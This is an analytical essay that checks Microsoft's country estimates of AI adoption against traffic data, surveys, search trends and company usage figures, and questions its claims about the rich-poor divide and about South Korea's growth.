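For Singapore, this is 75.2% × 7.6, or 5.7 visits a month. Malta is third with 4.4 visits, although only 36.4% of its internet users use ChatGPT, because they visit it twelve times a month on average. The share of users is the better match for Microsoft's measure:

| Country | Microsoft, first half of 2025 (ages 15 to 64) | ChatGPT users among internet users, April 2025 | Visits per ChatGPT user |
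|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 75.2% | 7.6 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 39.2% | 9.0 |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 41.2% | 7.7 |
| Netherlands | 36.3% | 42.7% | 8.2 |
| Austria | 29.1% | 27.9% | 8.1 |
| Denmark | 26.6% | 42.4% | 8.7 |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.9% | 8.2 |
| Finland | 25.6% | 28.9% | 7.9 |
| Lithuania | 21.0% | 46.3% | 9.3 |
| Greece | 17.7% | 33.5% | 6.8 |

Of the update's top 30 countries, 23 are also on Microsoft's list. The rank correlation between the two sources for these countries is 0.49, or 0.66 without Lithuania, whose ranks may again differ partly because of VPN traffic. The correlation would probably be higher if the World Bank's list included countries with little AI use.

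In several countries where Microsoft and Eurostat disagree, the traffic data fit Eurostat's survey better. Denmark has one of the highest shares of ChatGPT users, as it does in Eurostat's survey, so Microsoft's low figure for it looks even less credible. Microsoft ranks France and Spain fifth and sixth in the world, but neither is in the top 30 for visits per internet user. The exception is Finland, whose traffic is closer to Microsoft's low estimate than to the survey.

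Greece has the fewest visits per user of the 30 countries. This fits the earlier explanation that many Greeks use AI only occasionally.

The UAE is not in the top 30, so it presumably had fewer visits per internet user than Greece, which ranked 30th with 2.3. If ChatGPT users in the UAE visited the site eight times a month, the average for rich countries, fewer than 29% of internet users there used ChatGPT. Microsoft's estimate for all AI services was 59.4%, and use of other services can hardly explain a gap that large. VPNs could hide some use in the UAE, but Microsoft's phone step is at least as likely a cause, because the country's heavy phone traffic could make it add far too many users.

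### The OECD's count of visitors

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, uses data from a different traffic company, Similarweb, and counts people rather than visits. For each month from February 2024 to March 2026, the OECD divided the number of unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from each country by that country's total population. The paper covers members of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that works with the OECD.

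The OECD tracks visits to three services, compared with Microsoft's 19. It counts each person once, even if they visit several sites, and argues that nearly everyone who uses a smaller chatbot also visits one of the big three, so leaving out the smaller ones should miss few people. That assumption is reasonable for most of the countries the OECD covers, but it wouldn't work in China.

The average share of the population using these chatbots rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest share throughout and the largest gain, from 36% to 63%. The share more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye.

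Singapore's 63% looks like a perfect match for Microsoft's 63.4% in the first quarter of 2026, but the OECD's figure is a share of all people, including children and pensioners. About 72% of Singapore's people are between 15 and 64. If the others used AI at half the rate, the OECD's figures would correspond to these shares of the working-age population:

| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
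| OECD, converted | 42% | 73% |
| Microsoft | 58.6% | 63.4% |

Microsoft and the OECD report similar levels of AI use in the country, but different growth. In Microsoft's data, use was already widespread and grew slowly, while in the OECD's data it surged.

Traffic data are not clearly more reliable here, because the two traffic companies also disagree. Semrush estimated that ChatGPT had 4.4 million users in Singapore in April 2025, almost three quarters of the population. That is about twice the share that Similarweb found for three chatbots in January. The gap is more likely to come from Semrush counting a person with a laptop and a phone as two users than from growth, since few countries could double their share of users in three months. The OECD also warns that Similarweb's panel may be biased and that traffic is hard to estimate in small countries.

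Both traffic studies support Microsoft's finding that AI use grew unusually fast in East Asia. Microsoft's figure for Japan rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, a larger rise than in most countries but much smaller than the rise in the OECD's figure. In South Korea, Liu and colleagues report that monthly visits to ChatGPT rose almost fourfold, from 28.5 million in April 2024 to 112.1 million in April 2025, while worldwide visits roughly doubled. Some of the Korean increase may have been temporary, because the craze for Ghibli pictures peaked that April. The increase also came before Microsoft's estimate for South Korea jumped in the second half of 2025.

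### ChatGPT on phones and computers

Researchers can also use traffic data to test Microsoft's assumption that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their other internet use. Liu and Wang found that less than half of ChatGPT's traffic in early 2024 came from mobile devices, compared with more than 80% for Google and YouTube.

If phones had 45% of ChatGPT's traffic, the ratio of phone to computer traffic would be about 0.8, compared with 2.1 for all websites in late 2025. In the invented country from the worked example, AI User Share would be 34.7% with a mobile factor of 2.1 and 20.8% with a factor of 0.8. This suggests that Microsoft's phone step could have added far too many users in 2024.

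The error has probably shrunk since then, and it may have reversed. The Decoder's *Chatbots are now rivaling social networks* reports a Similarweb analysis from late 2025, which found that visits to AI websites grew by 76% in a year while sessions in AI phone apps grew fivefold. StatCounter's ratio for general web traffic would not reflect this shift. Microsoft's estimates could therefore have started too high and then missed much of the growth on phones, which would help to explain why AI use in Singapore grows so slowly in its data. Counts of website visitors also miss people who use only an app, so the OECD's growth figures may be too low as well.

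### Google searches for "ChatGPT"

Misra and colleagues took the search data for their comparison from Google Trends, a tool that shows how popular a search term is in different places. Besides Peru, Nepal and Pakistan, they name Sri Lanka and Panama as countries with exceptionally high interest in ChatGPT, and they write that this "strengthens the credibility" of AI User Share. They don't report a correlation across all countries, and their own table gives the five a mixed result:

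| Country | AI User Share, first half of 2025 | Share among the connected population |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Peru | 13.4% | 16.2% |
| Nepal | 12.3% | 21.6% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Sri Lanka | 6.2% | 12.0% |

Only Panama is above the world figure of 15.1%. The second column is the fairer comparison, because people without internet access can't search Google either. The average in that column is about 20%. Panama, Nepal and Pakistan are above it, but Peru and Sri Lanka are below. Sri Lanka has one of the lowest AI User Shares of any country with its own estimate. If its people are exceptionally keen on ChatGPT, the search data are evidence against Microsoft's estimate.

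The researchers' link for the comparison also leads to a single day of searches for "chatgp", missing the final "t". One day is too short for comparing countries, since an exam period or a news story could change their order.

Even a year of searches would be weak evidence for how many people use AI. Google Trends shows a term's share of all searches in a country, not the number of people who searched for it. A newcomer may search for "ChatGPT" every time they use it, while a regular user opens the app directly. The researchers could still have used search data to look for large errors, such as a country with high interest in ChatGPT and hardly any users in Microsoft's data, and Sri Lanka would have been a good country to check first.

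Searches are more useful for checking changes over time. Liu and Wang compared worldwide searches for "ChatGPT" with Semrush's figures for monthly visits and found that both rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch and slowed after mid-2023.

### Claude and ChatGPT use by country

AI companies know more about their own users than any traffic company does, but they publish little of it by country. Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, publishes an index of how intensively each country uses its chatbot:

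Anthropic AI Usage Index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

A country with an index of 1 uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Denmark's index was 2.1 in November 2025, so it used Claude about twice as much as expected.

Dividing a country's AI User Share by the world figure gives a roughly comparable number. The table uses index values that Anthropic published in September 2025 and Microsoft's estimates for the first half of that year:

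| Country | Claude use relative to population | AI User Share relative to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| India | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The order is similar except for India, but the differences between countries are much larger for Claude. This doesn't show that Microsoft understates these differences, because Anthropic measures the amount of use, so a programmer who uses Claude all day raises the index far more than someone who asks one question a week. About a third of conversations on Claude's website involve computing or mathematics, so countries with many programmers rank high. Anthropic's top five are Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, but Israel is only 12th in Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025.

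Claude is also a small part of the market, with less than 2% of visits to the 60 leading AI tools in Semrush's data for April 2025. A country where nearly everyone uses ChatGPT or Gemini could have a very low index.

ChatGPT's users are a much larger group, so OpenAI's data should be the best of these company sources. However, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person rather than by users. A country where 100,000 people send 20 messages a day would rank above one with the same population where 150,000 people send ten. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. A country can therefore climb the ranking because its existing users have become more active.

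According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the data cover only personal accounts and exclude the coding tool Codex and countries where OpenAI doesn't operate. The ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so they can't be used to calculate how many people in Japan or Brazil use ChatGPT.

OpenAI's ranking is still useful for checking Microsoft's trends. Japan rose from 43rd to 35th place between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and Microsoft also reported a large gain for Japan in early 2026. The OECD's data for 2025 are consistent with both, so Japan's rapid growth is among the better-supported findings in Microsoft's reports.

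OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* names Singapore and the Netherlands as examples of countries where the largest share of people use ChatGPT. Singapore also ranks first or second in the rankings by Microsoft, the World Bank, the OECD and Anthropic. So far, only Microsoft ranks the UAE first, and none of the other sources puts it near the top. That doesn't prove Microsoft's ranking wrong, because the OECD and OpenAI may not have mentioned the UAE.

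### Checking the world total

OpenAI's worldwide user counts are a simple check on Microsoft's total. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was 16.3% of 5.33 billion working-age people, or about 869 million users of all AI services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8%, or about a billion users, and in August OpenAI wrote that more than a billion people used ChatGPT.

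The ChatGPT counts need some reductions before they can be compared with Microsoft's:

- **Duplicate accounts.** Some people have one account for work and another for private use, or open a second one to get around the limits of the free version.
- **Age.** Some users are under 15 or over 64.

Other differences make the ChatGPT counts too low for the comparison. The counts leave out people who use only other services, including almost all AI users in China. A weekly count also leaves out people who used ChatGPT earlier in the month but not that week, whom Microsoft would include if it recorded their visit.

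No source shows how many accounts are duplicates, so the table assumes that 10% are, and that 10% of the remaining people are outside the age range. It also subtracts Microsoft's estimate for China from the world total.

| | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's total | 869 million | 1,002 million |
| Of these, in China | 159 million | 160 million |
| Outside China | 710 million | 842 million |
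| ChatGPT users after the reductions | 648 million | 810 million |
| Left for everyone else outside China | 62 million | 32 million |

(The Chinese figure in the last column is for the first quarter.)

That figure of 62 million is too low for 2025, because it would have to include everyone outside China who used Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI but not ChatGPT, as well as people who used ChatGPT less than once a week. In the Ipsos poll of March 2026, 50% of American adults had used AI in the past week but only 31% had used ChatGPT, a difference of about 50 million people in the United States alone.

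CNNIC's survey implies that about a fifth of AI users in China are outside the age range. If the same were true of ChatGPT's users, the gap between Microsoft's total and ChatGPT's adjusted user count would grow to 134 million people in the second half of 2025 and 122 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI doesn't specify the period for its count of one billion users. If the count is monthly, the 2026 gap would be even wider, because the count would already include people who don't use ChatGPT every week.

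DataReportal's count fits Microsoft's total better. Its *Digital 2026* report put the number of people who use AI at more than a billion in October 2025. The count covers only standalone tools, so it omits Meta AI inside WhatsApp and AI features in office software. If 10% to 20% of these people were outside Microsoft's age range, at least 800 to 900 million would remain, which is close to Microsoft's 869 million.

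Microsoft's total still looks low. Outside China, the ChatGPT comparison suggests that Microsoft is missing some users, though how many depends on assumptions about duplicate accounts and users' ages. The evidence is much stronger for China, where CNNIC counted about 325 million more working-age users than Microsoft estimated.

### Microsoft's 1.2 billion users

When Microsoft announced its first report in November 2025, it said that over 1.2 billion people "have used AI tools", but its AI User Share of 15.1% implies about 800 million working-age users.

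Both numbers could be right if 1.2 billion people had tried AI at some point and 800 million were still using it. A third of those who had tried it would then have stopped, or would use it too rarely to appear in the data. But the report's wording, as quoted in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, is "more than 1.2 billion users in under 36 months", which most readers would take to mean current users.

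Microsoft's published method also cannot count everyone who has ever used AI. It measures use during a given period, and the data Misra and colleagues describe go back only to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and then stopped using AI would not be in the estimate.

Microsoft more likely applied the working-age percentage to the whole population, the same mix-up as in its January report. That would give 1.24 billion.

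The number could still be close to the truth. More people have tried AI than use it now, and Microsoft probably undercounts current users. But AI User Share implies 800 million users for early 2025.

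## What the figures show about rich and poor countries

The subtitle of the January 2026 report is "A Widening Digital Divide". Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of richer economies and a Global South of poorer ones, and AI User Share rose faster in the North. Microsoft's May issue continues the series, and RYT9 and 凤凰网 give the figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Relative growth, North | Relative growth, South |
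|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | – | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 4.7% | 5.2% |

Microsoft wrote in January that AI use in the North "grew nearly twice as fast" as in the South, and in May that it grew more than twice as fast. Both statements are true only if growth is measured in percentage points. In relative terms, the two groups grew at almost the same rate in the second half of 2025. The North grew faster in early 2026, and the South grew slightly faster in the second quarter. Only the difference in early 2026 is too large to come from rounding. Over the whole series, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

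Percentage points are the right measure of who has the technology now, such as what part of a country's workforce has some practice with chatbots. If AI makes people more productive, a gap of 12.6 points matters more than one of 9.8, whatever the growth rates were. Relative growth is better for questions about pace, such as how large the market for AI services in Africa might be in two years. Neither measure shows where most new users live, which also depends on population. The world figure of 18.8% is much closer to the South's 16.2% than to the North's 28.8%, which implies that the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people. About two thirds of the roughly 200 million users added since early 2025 are therefore in the South.

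Microsoft reports growth sometimes in percentage points and sometimes in relative terms. In January it noted that the ten economies with the largest gains were all high-income, which is true in points. But Thailand's gain of 1.6 points was a relative increase of 17.6%, while the UAE's gain of 4.5 points was a relative increase of less than 8%. In the May issue, Microsoft measures the divide in points but ranks the fastest-growing economies by relative growth, which puts Thailand, Mongolia, Iran and Laos near the top.

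The gap in percentage points can also widen when poor countries follow the same path as rich ones a few years later. Suppose AI use in a rich country goes from 5% to 15%, 35%, 60%, 75% and 80% in successive years, and a poor country does the same two years later. The gap is 30 points in the third year, 45 in the fourth, 40 in the fifth and 20 in the sixth, although the poor country is always two years behind. The length of the delay might be the best measure of the divide, but Microsoft's series is too short to show whether the delay is growing. In mid-2026 the South had not yet reached the North's level of early 2025. At its recent pace it would get there in 2028, about three years after the North.

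The formula produces some of the widening. Suppose the share of Microsoft users who use AI rises from 25% to 27% in two countries, both with a mobile factor of 1.2. In the country with a device factor of 1, AI User Share rises from 47.5% to 50.7%. In the country with a device factor of 0.2, it rises from 10.7% to 11.5%. The gap widens by 2.3 percentage points, although AI use rose by the same amount among computer users in both countries. That widening is real if people without computers don't use AI, but it doesn't show that adoption has slowed in poor countries.

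### China's effect on the gap

Neither the January report nor the May issue lists which countries are in the North and which are in the South. China must be in the South, because it has 18% of the world's working-age people and the entire North has only about a fifth. China makes up about 23% of the South's working-age population, so its unreliable estimate strongly affects the South's figure.

China's AI User Share rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. Without China, the South's share would have risen from about 13.4% to 15.1%, a relative increase of 12%, compared with 11% in the North. This was the one period in which the North's share clearly grew faster in relative terms, but only if China is counted in the South. Chinese counts of app users show rapid growth that Microsoft missed.

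With those app counts for China (22% of working-age people in mid-2025 and 41% a year later), the South's share would have risen from about 14.6% to 21.9% over the year, and the gap would have narrowed from 8.3 points to 6.9. This comparison favours the South, because it corrects an undercount in China but none in the North. If Microsoft counts only about half of the users throughout the North, as the American survey suggests for the United States, the North's true gain would be about 12 points and the gap would have widened. Microsoft's data are good evidence that a larger share of people use AI in rich countries than in poor ones, but weak evidence on whether the gap is growing.

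### The link with income

In the technical paper, Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per person. They compare AI with electricity, internet access and digital skills, which are also more common in richer countries. They describe the four as a funnel, because people need electricity to go online and some digital skill to use a chatbot.

Some of the correlation between AI User Share and income comes from how Microsoft calculates AI User Share. Microsoft multiplies the AI share of its users by the device factor, which is higher in rich countries because people there own more computers and tablets. If 25% of Microsoft users in every country used AI, and the mobile factor was 1.2 everywhere, AI User Share would still range from 5.4% in the country with the fewest devices to 47.5% in the countries with the most. In the January report, every economy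 except the UAE and Singapore is between 5.1% and 46.4%. Differences in device ownership alone could therefore produce nearly the whole observed range and a strong correlation with income.

Richer European countries do have a larger share of people who use AI. In Eurostat's survey, which asks people whether they use it, the rank correlation between that share and GDP per person was 0.82 across 22 European countries. The same pattern probably holds worldwide, since people with neither a computer nor a phone can't use a chatbot. It is unclear whether people in rich countries are also more likely to use AI once they have a device. This matters for policy because cheaper devices would do little for people who have no use for AI.

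Three kinds of data could separate income from device ownership:

- Microsoft could publish the AI share of its users in each country before it applies the device factor. If the correlation with income fell from 0.83 to, say, 0.3, most of the link would come from devices. This would be the cheapest test, because Microsoft already has the numbers.
- Counts of website visitors, like those the OECD takes from Similarweb, don't involve Microsoft's device formula. But the OECD's analysis includes few of the poorest countries, where the question is most important.
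- A household survey could ask about income, devices and AI use together. Researchers could then compare people who own the same devices but live in richer or poorer countries.

The link with income has large exceptions. Vietnam's AI User Share in the first half of 2025 was 21.2% and Thailand's only 9.1%, although Thailand's GDP per person is about two thirds higher. Jordan had 25.4%, the same as Bulgaria, which is more than three times as rich. If the estimates are right, these cases would be good places to look for causes other than income. But the estimates may be wrong, because Microsoft's ranking of European countries often put two countries with similar incomes in the wrong order.

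Misra and colleagues also noticed that AI User Share levels off among the richest countries, at about 25% to 40%, and suggested a "potential ceiling to AI adoption given current conditions". But at least twelve economies were above 40% by the second quarter of 2026, up from five in the first half of 2025. Ireland, France and Norway had passed 49%, according to RYT9. The levelling off may partly come from the device factor, which probably can't exceed 1. Once a country had enough computers to reach that value, more computers wouldn't raise its estimate.

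### AI use among people who are online

Misra and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to AI use in poor countries is "access, not a lack of demand among those already online". Of the 111 economies that have their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet use had an average AI User Share of only 9%. Counting only people with internet access, their average was 23%, compared with 20% in the other economies.

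Which group ranks higher depends on the averaging method. The published averages are higher for the 15 economies with the lowest internet use than for the others, but simple averages from the paper's full table reverse that order, at about 21% for the 15 and 23% for the others. The published averages probably give more weight to countries with more people. Pakistan would then strongly raise the low-internet group's average, because it has about a third of the group's working-age people and a figure of 33%. Without Pakistan, the group's weighted average falls to roughly 18%, below the 20% for the other economies.

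Pakistan's 33% depends in turn on the share of Pakistanis who use the internet, which the table implies is 29%. If that share were 45%, the share of connected Pakistanis who use AI would be 21%.

The age groups don't match either. AI User Share covers people aged 15 to 64, but the internet statistics cover all ages. This hardly matters in Norway, where nearly everyone is online, but it matters a lot in Zambia, where over 40% of the population is under 15. About 34% of all Zambians are online, and dividing Zambia's AI User Share of 11.7% by that figure gives the published estimate that 34% of its internet users use AI. But suppose 55% of Zambians are of working age and they make up 90% of the country's internet users. Then 56% of working-age Zambians are online, and 21% of those use AI.

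#### Burundi's 55%

The strangest values in the table come from regional averages. Burundi has too little data for its own estimate, so Microsoft gives it the East African average of 6.37%. Only about 11.6% of Burundians use the internet, and

6.37% / 11.6% ≈ 55%

The 55% figure for AI use among people online in Burundi isn't based on any data about AI use there. The only Burundian number in the calculation is the rate of internet use. Taken literally, the figure means that people online in Burundi, where GDP per person is $193, are more likely to use AI than people online in Norway (46%). If Burundians who are online used AI at the 22.6% rate listed for Tanzania, which has the same regional average, Burundi's AI User Share would be 2.6%. The same procedure produces the high values for Chad (51%), Burkina Faso (48%) and Malawi (46%). None of these countries is in the researchers' comparison.

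The device factor's minimum of 0.1, which the researchers chose, adds to the problem. In the earlier example of a country with 0.02 devices per working-age person, the minimum raises AI User Share from 1.1% to 5.4%. If 11.6% of the people there are online, as in Burundi, the estimated share of connected people who use AI rises from 9% to 47%, so most of that estimate would come from the minimum.

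The researchers single out Zambia, Pakistan, Guatemala and Côte d'Ivoire. These four countries are the best evidence for the claim because Microsoft had enough data to estimate each one separately instead of using regional averages. But the constant affects their estimates too. With 0.1 devices per person and the same AI use as before, the constant raises AI User Share from 5.4% to 9.8%. In a country with Zambia's internet use, this raises the estimated share of internet users who use AI from 16% to 28%.

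#### How much of the gap internet access explains

The May issue allows a broader check, because Microsoft gives rates of internet access and digital skills for the whole North and South:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI User Share | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI User Share ÷ internet access | 30.5% | 23.4% |
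| AI User Share ÷ digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% |

By Microsoft's figures, people online in the South are therefore less likely to use AI than people online in the North. If the South had the North's internet access, and its connected people used AI at the same rate as now, its AI User Share would rise from 15.4% to 21.1%. The gap would shrink from 12.1 points to 6.4. The same calculation for digital skills leaves a gap of 5.1 points. Microsoft blames the divide on electricity, internet access and digital skills, but in this simple calculation they account for only about half of it. Language may explain some of the rest, since chatbots have worked best in English, as The Star notes, and the undercount in China may also contribute.

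Even that half is probably too high. The Zambians and Pakistanis who are already online tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than those who aren't, and people who come online later may have less use for a chatbot. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected people may differ in digital skills and could take up AI more slowly. The comparison of 23% with 20% is too fragile to support the idea of hidden demand, though the idea is plausible, and free chatbots that understand spoken questions in local languages could make it more so. A survey of people who recently came online would be much more convincing, especially if it followed them for a year or two.

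### Explanations for South Korea's rise

South Korea's share has grown faster than that of almost any other economy in the series. After a record gain in the second half of 2025, it rose by another 6.4 points in early 2026, again the largest gain in Microsoft's tables. That moved the country from 18th to 16th place, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Its share reached 40.6% in the second quarter, which put it in 12th place, according to the Korea Herald graphic *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026). Microsoft presents the country as a success that others can learn from, so it matters whether its three explanations for the growth (government policy, better Korean-language models and a craze for AI pictures) are right.

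The increase to explain is from 25.9% to 30.7%, which is growth of 18.5%. Microsoft's chart gives 81.4%, but it is mislabelled and apparently counts from October 2024. Microsoft puts growth since that month at 35% for the world and 25% for the United States. The American figure is hard to reconcile with the technical paper. If it measures growth up to the 28.3% of late 2025, American use was about 22.6% in October 2024, but Misra and colleagues described it as steady at about 25% around that time.

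#### The picture craze

The craze for Ghibli-style pictures came before the half-year in which South Korea's share jumped, but it could still be a cause because Microsoft's figures are averages over several months. If the share had been 22% from January to March and 30% from April onward, it would have averaged 26% in the first half of the year and 30% in the second. Those averages are close to the published 25.9% and 30.7%, even though the share would not have grown after April.

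The craze for ChatGPT cartoon portraits in April 2025 can't easily explain why South Korea gained nearly ten percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. People who discovered ChatGPT that way would already have been in the earlier figures. Some may have told their friends about ChatGPT, but the portraits were no longer new by then.

#### Better Korean

Microsoft supports the language explanation with scores on the Korean university entrance exam, where GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. In January, Microsoft called GPT-4o the turning point for Korean speakers. In the May issue, it connects the rise in late 2025 with GPT-5 instead. The new explanation fits the dates better, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But the exam scores improved much more with GPT-4o than with GPT-5, and a model that scores 75 can already draft an email in good Korean.

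If better language skills in AI models drive adoption, use should grow most where models improved most in the local language. Growth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 partly fits this. AI User Share rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 14% to 19% in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. But it rose by only 20% in Indonesia and Bangladesh, although Indonesian and Bengali are among the 14 languages in the benchmark that Microsoft cites as evidence of progress. It rose by more than 30% in Thailand and Mongolia, although the benchmark includes neither Thai nor Mongolian. Fast relative growth is also easier from a low starting level, which complicates the comparison.

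Still, language is the most promising of the three explanations, because it can account for growth in several Asian countries at once. Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest in the May issue are in Asia, and South Korea's policies can't have caused the increases in Thailand or Mongolia.

#### Government policy

Policy is the weakest explanation for South Korea's jump in late 2025. The government reorganized its national AI committee in September and later announced plans for more AI-focused science high schools. The planned schools couldn't have added any users yet, and reorganizing a committee doesn't lead many people to start using ChatGPT within three months. Microsoft also lists the AI Basic Act, but parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect only in January 2026. Bringing AI into schools, offices and public services could have a quicker effect. Microsoft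 mentions this but doesn't report how many people started using AI because of it.

Microsoft similarly attributes the UAE's lead to having a minister for AI since 2017, early use of AI in public services and high public trust. It cites a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which trust in AI was 67% in the UAE, compared with 32% in the United States and a similar share in Western Europe. But Ireland and France have far higher AI User Shares than the United States, so trust doesn't explain the differences among those countries. High trust may also be a result of widespread AI use rather than a cause.

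According to Digital Today's summary, Microsoft attributes growth across Asia to long-term investment in digital infrastructure, national AI strategies, consumer acceptance, better models in local languages and the ability to adopt new technology quickly. The list is so long that almost any fast-growing economy would probably fit it, and a useful explanation also has to predict where use grows slowly.

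#### What would count as evidence

Misra and colleagues say their method can detect the effects of a product launch within days or weeks. Microsoft could therefore use data it already has to make a weekly chart for South Korea, which would show whether use jumped in April 2025, in August or at neither time. The May issue has a similar chart for Japan, with OpenAI's releases marked on it. But that chart shows three-month averages, which spread a sudden jump over several months. It also marks five releases in little more than a year, so almost any increase would come soon after one of them.

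Each explanation also needs a comparison group:

- For the picture craze, Microsoft could follow Koreans who first visited an AI site in April 2025 and see how many still used AI that autumn. If they stayed about as often as people who started in February, the craze probably had a lasting effect.
- For language, it could compare Koreans who use Windows in Korean with those who use it in English. Better Korean should matter much more to the first group.
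- For policy, researchers could use programmes that reach some schools or regions before others. If AI use rises first where the programme starts first, policy is a likely cause.

Researchers could also survey new users in South Korea about why they started using generative AI. People aren't always good at explaining their own habits, but they would probably remember if they had first opened ChatGPT to turn a family photo into a cartoon.
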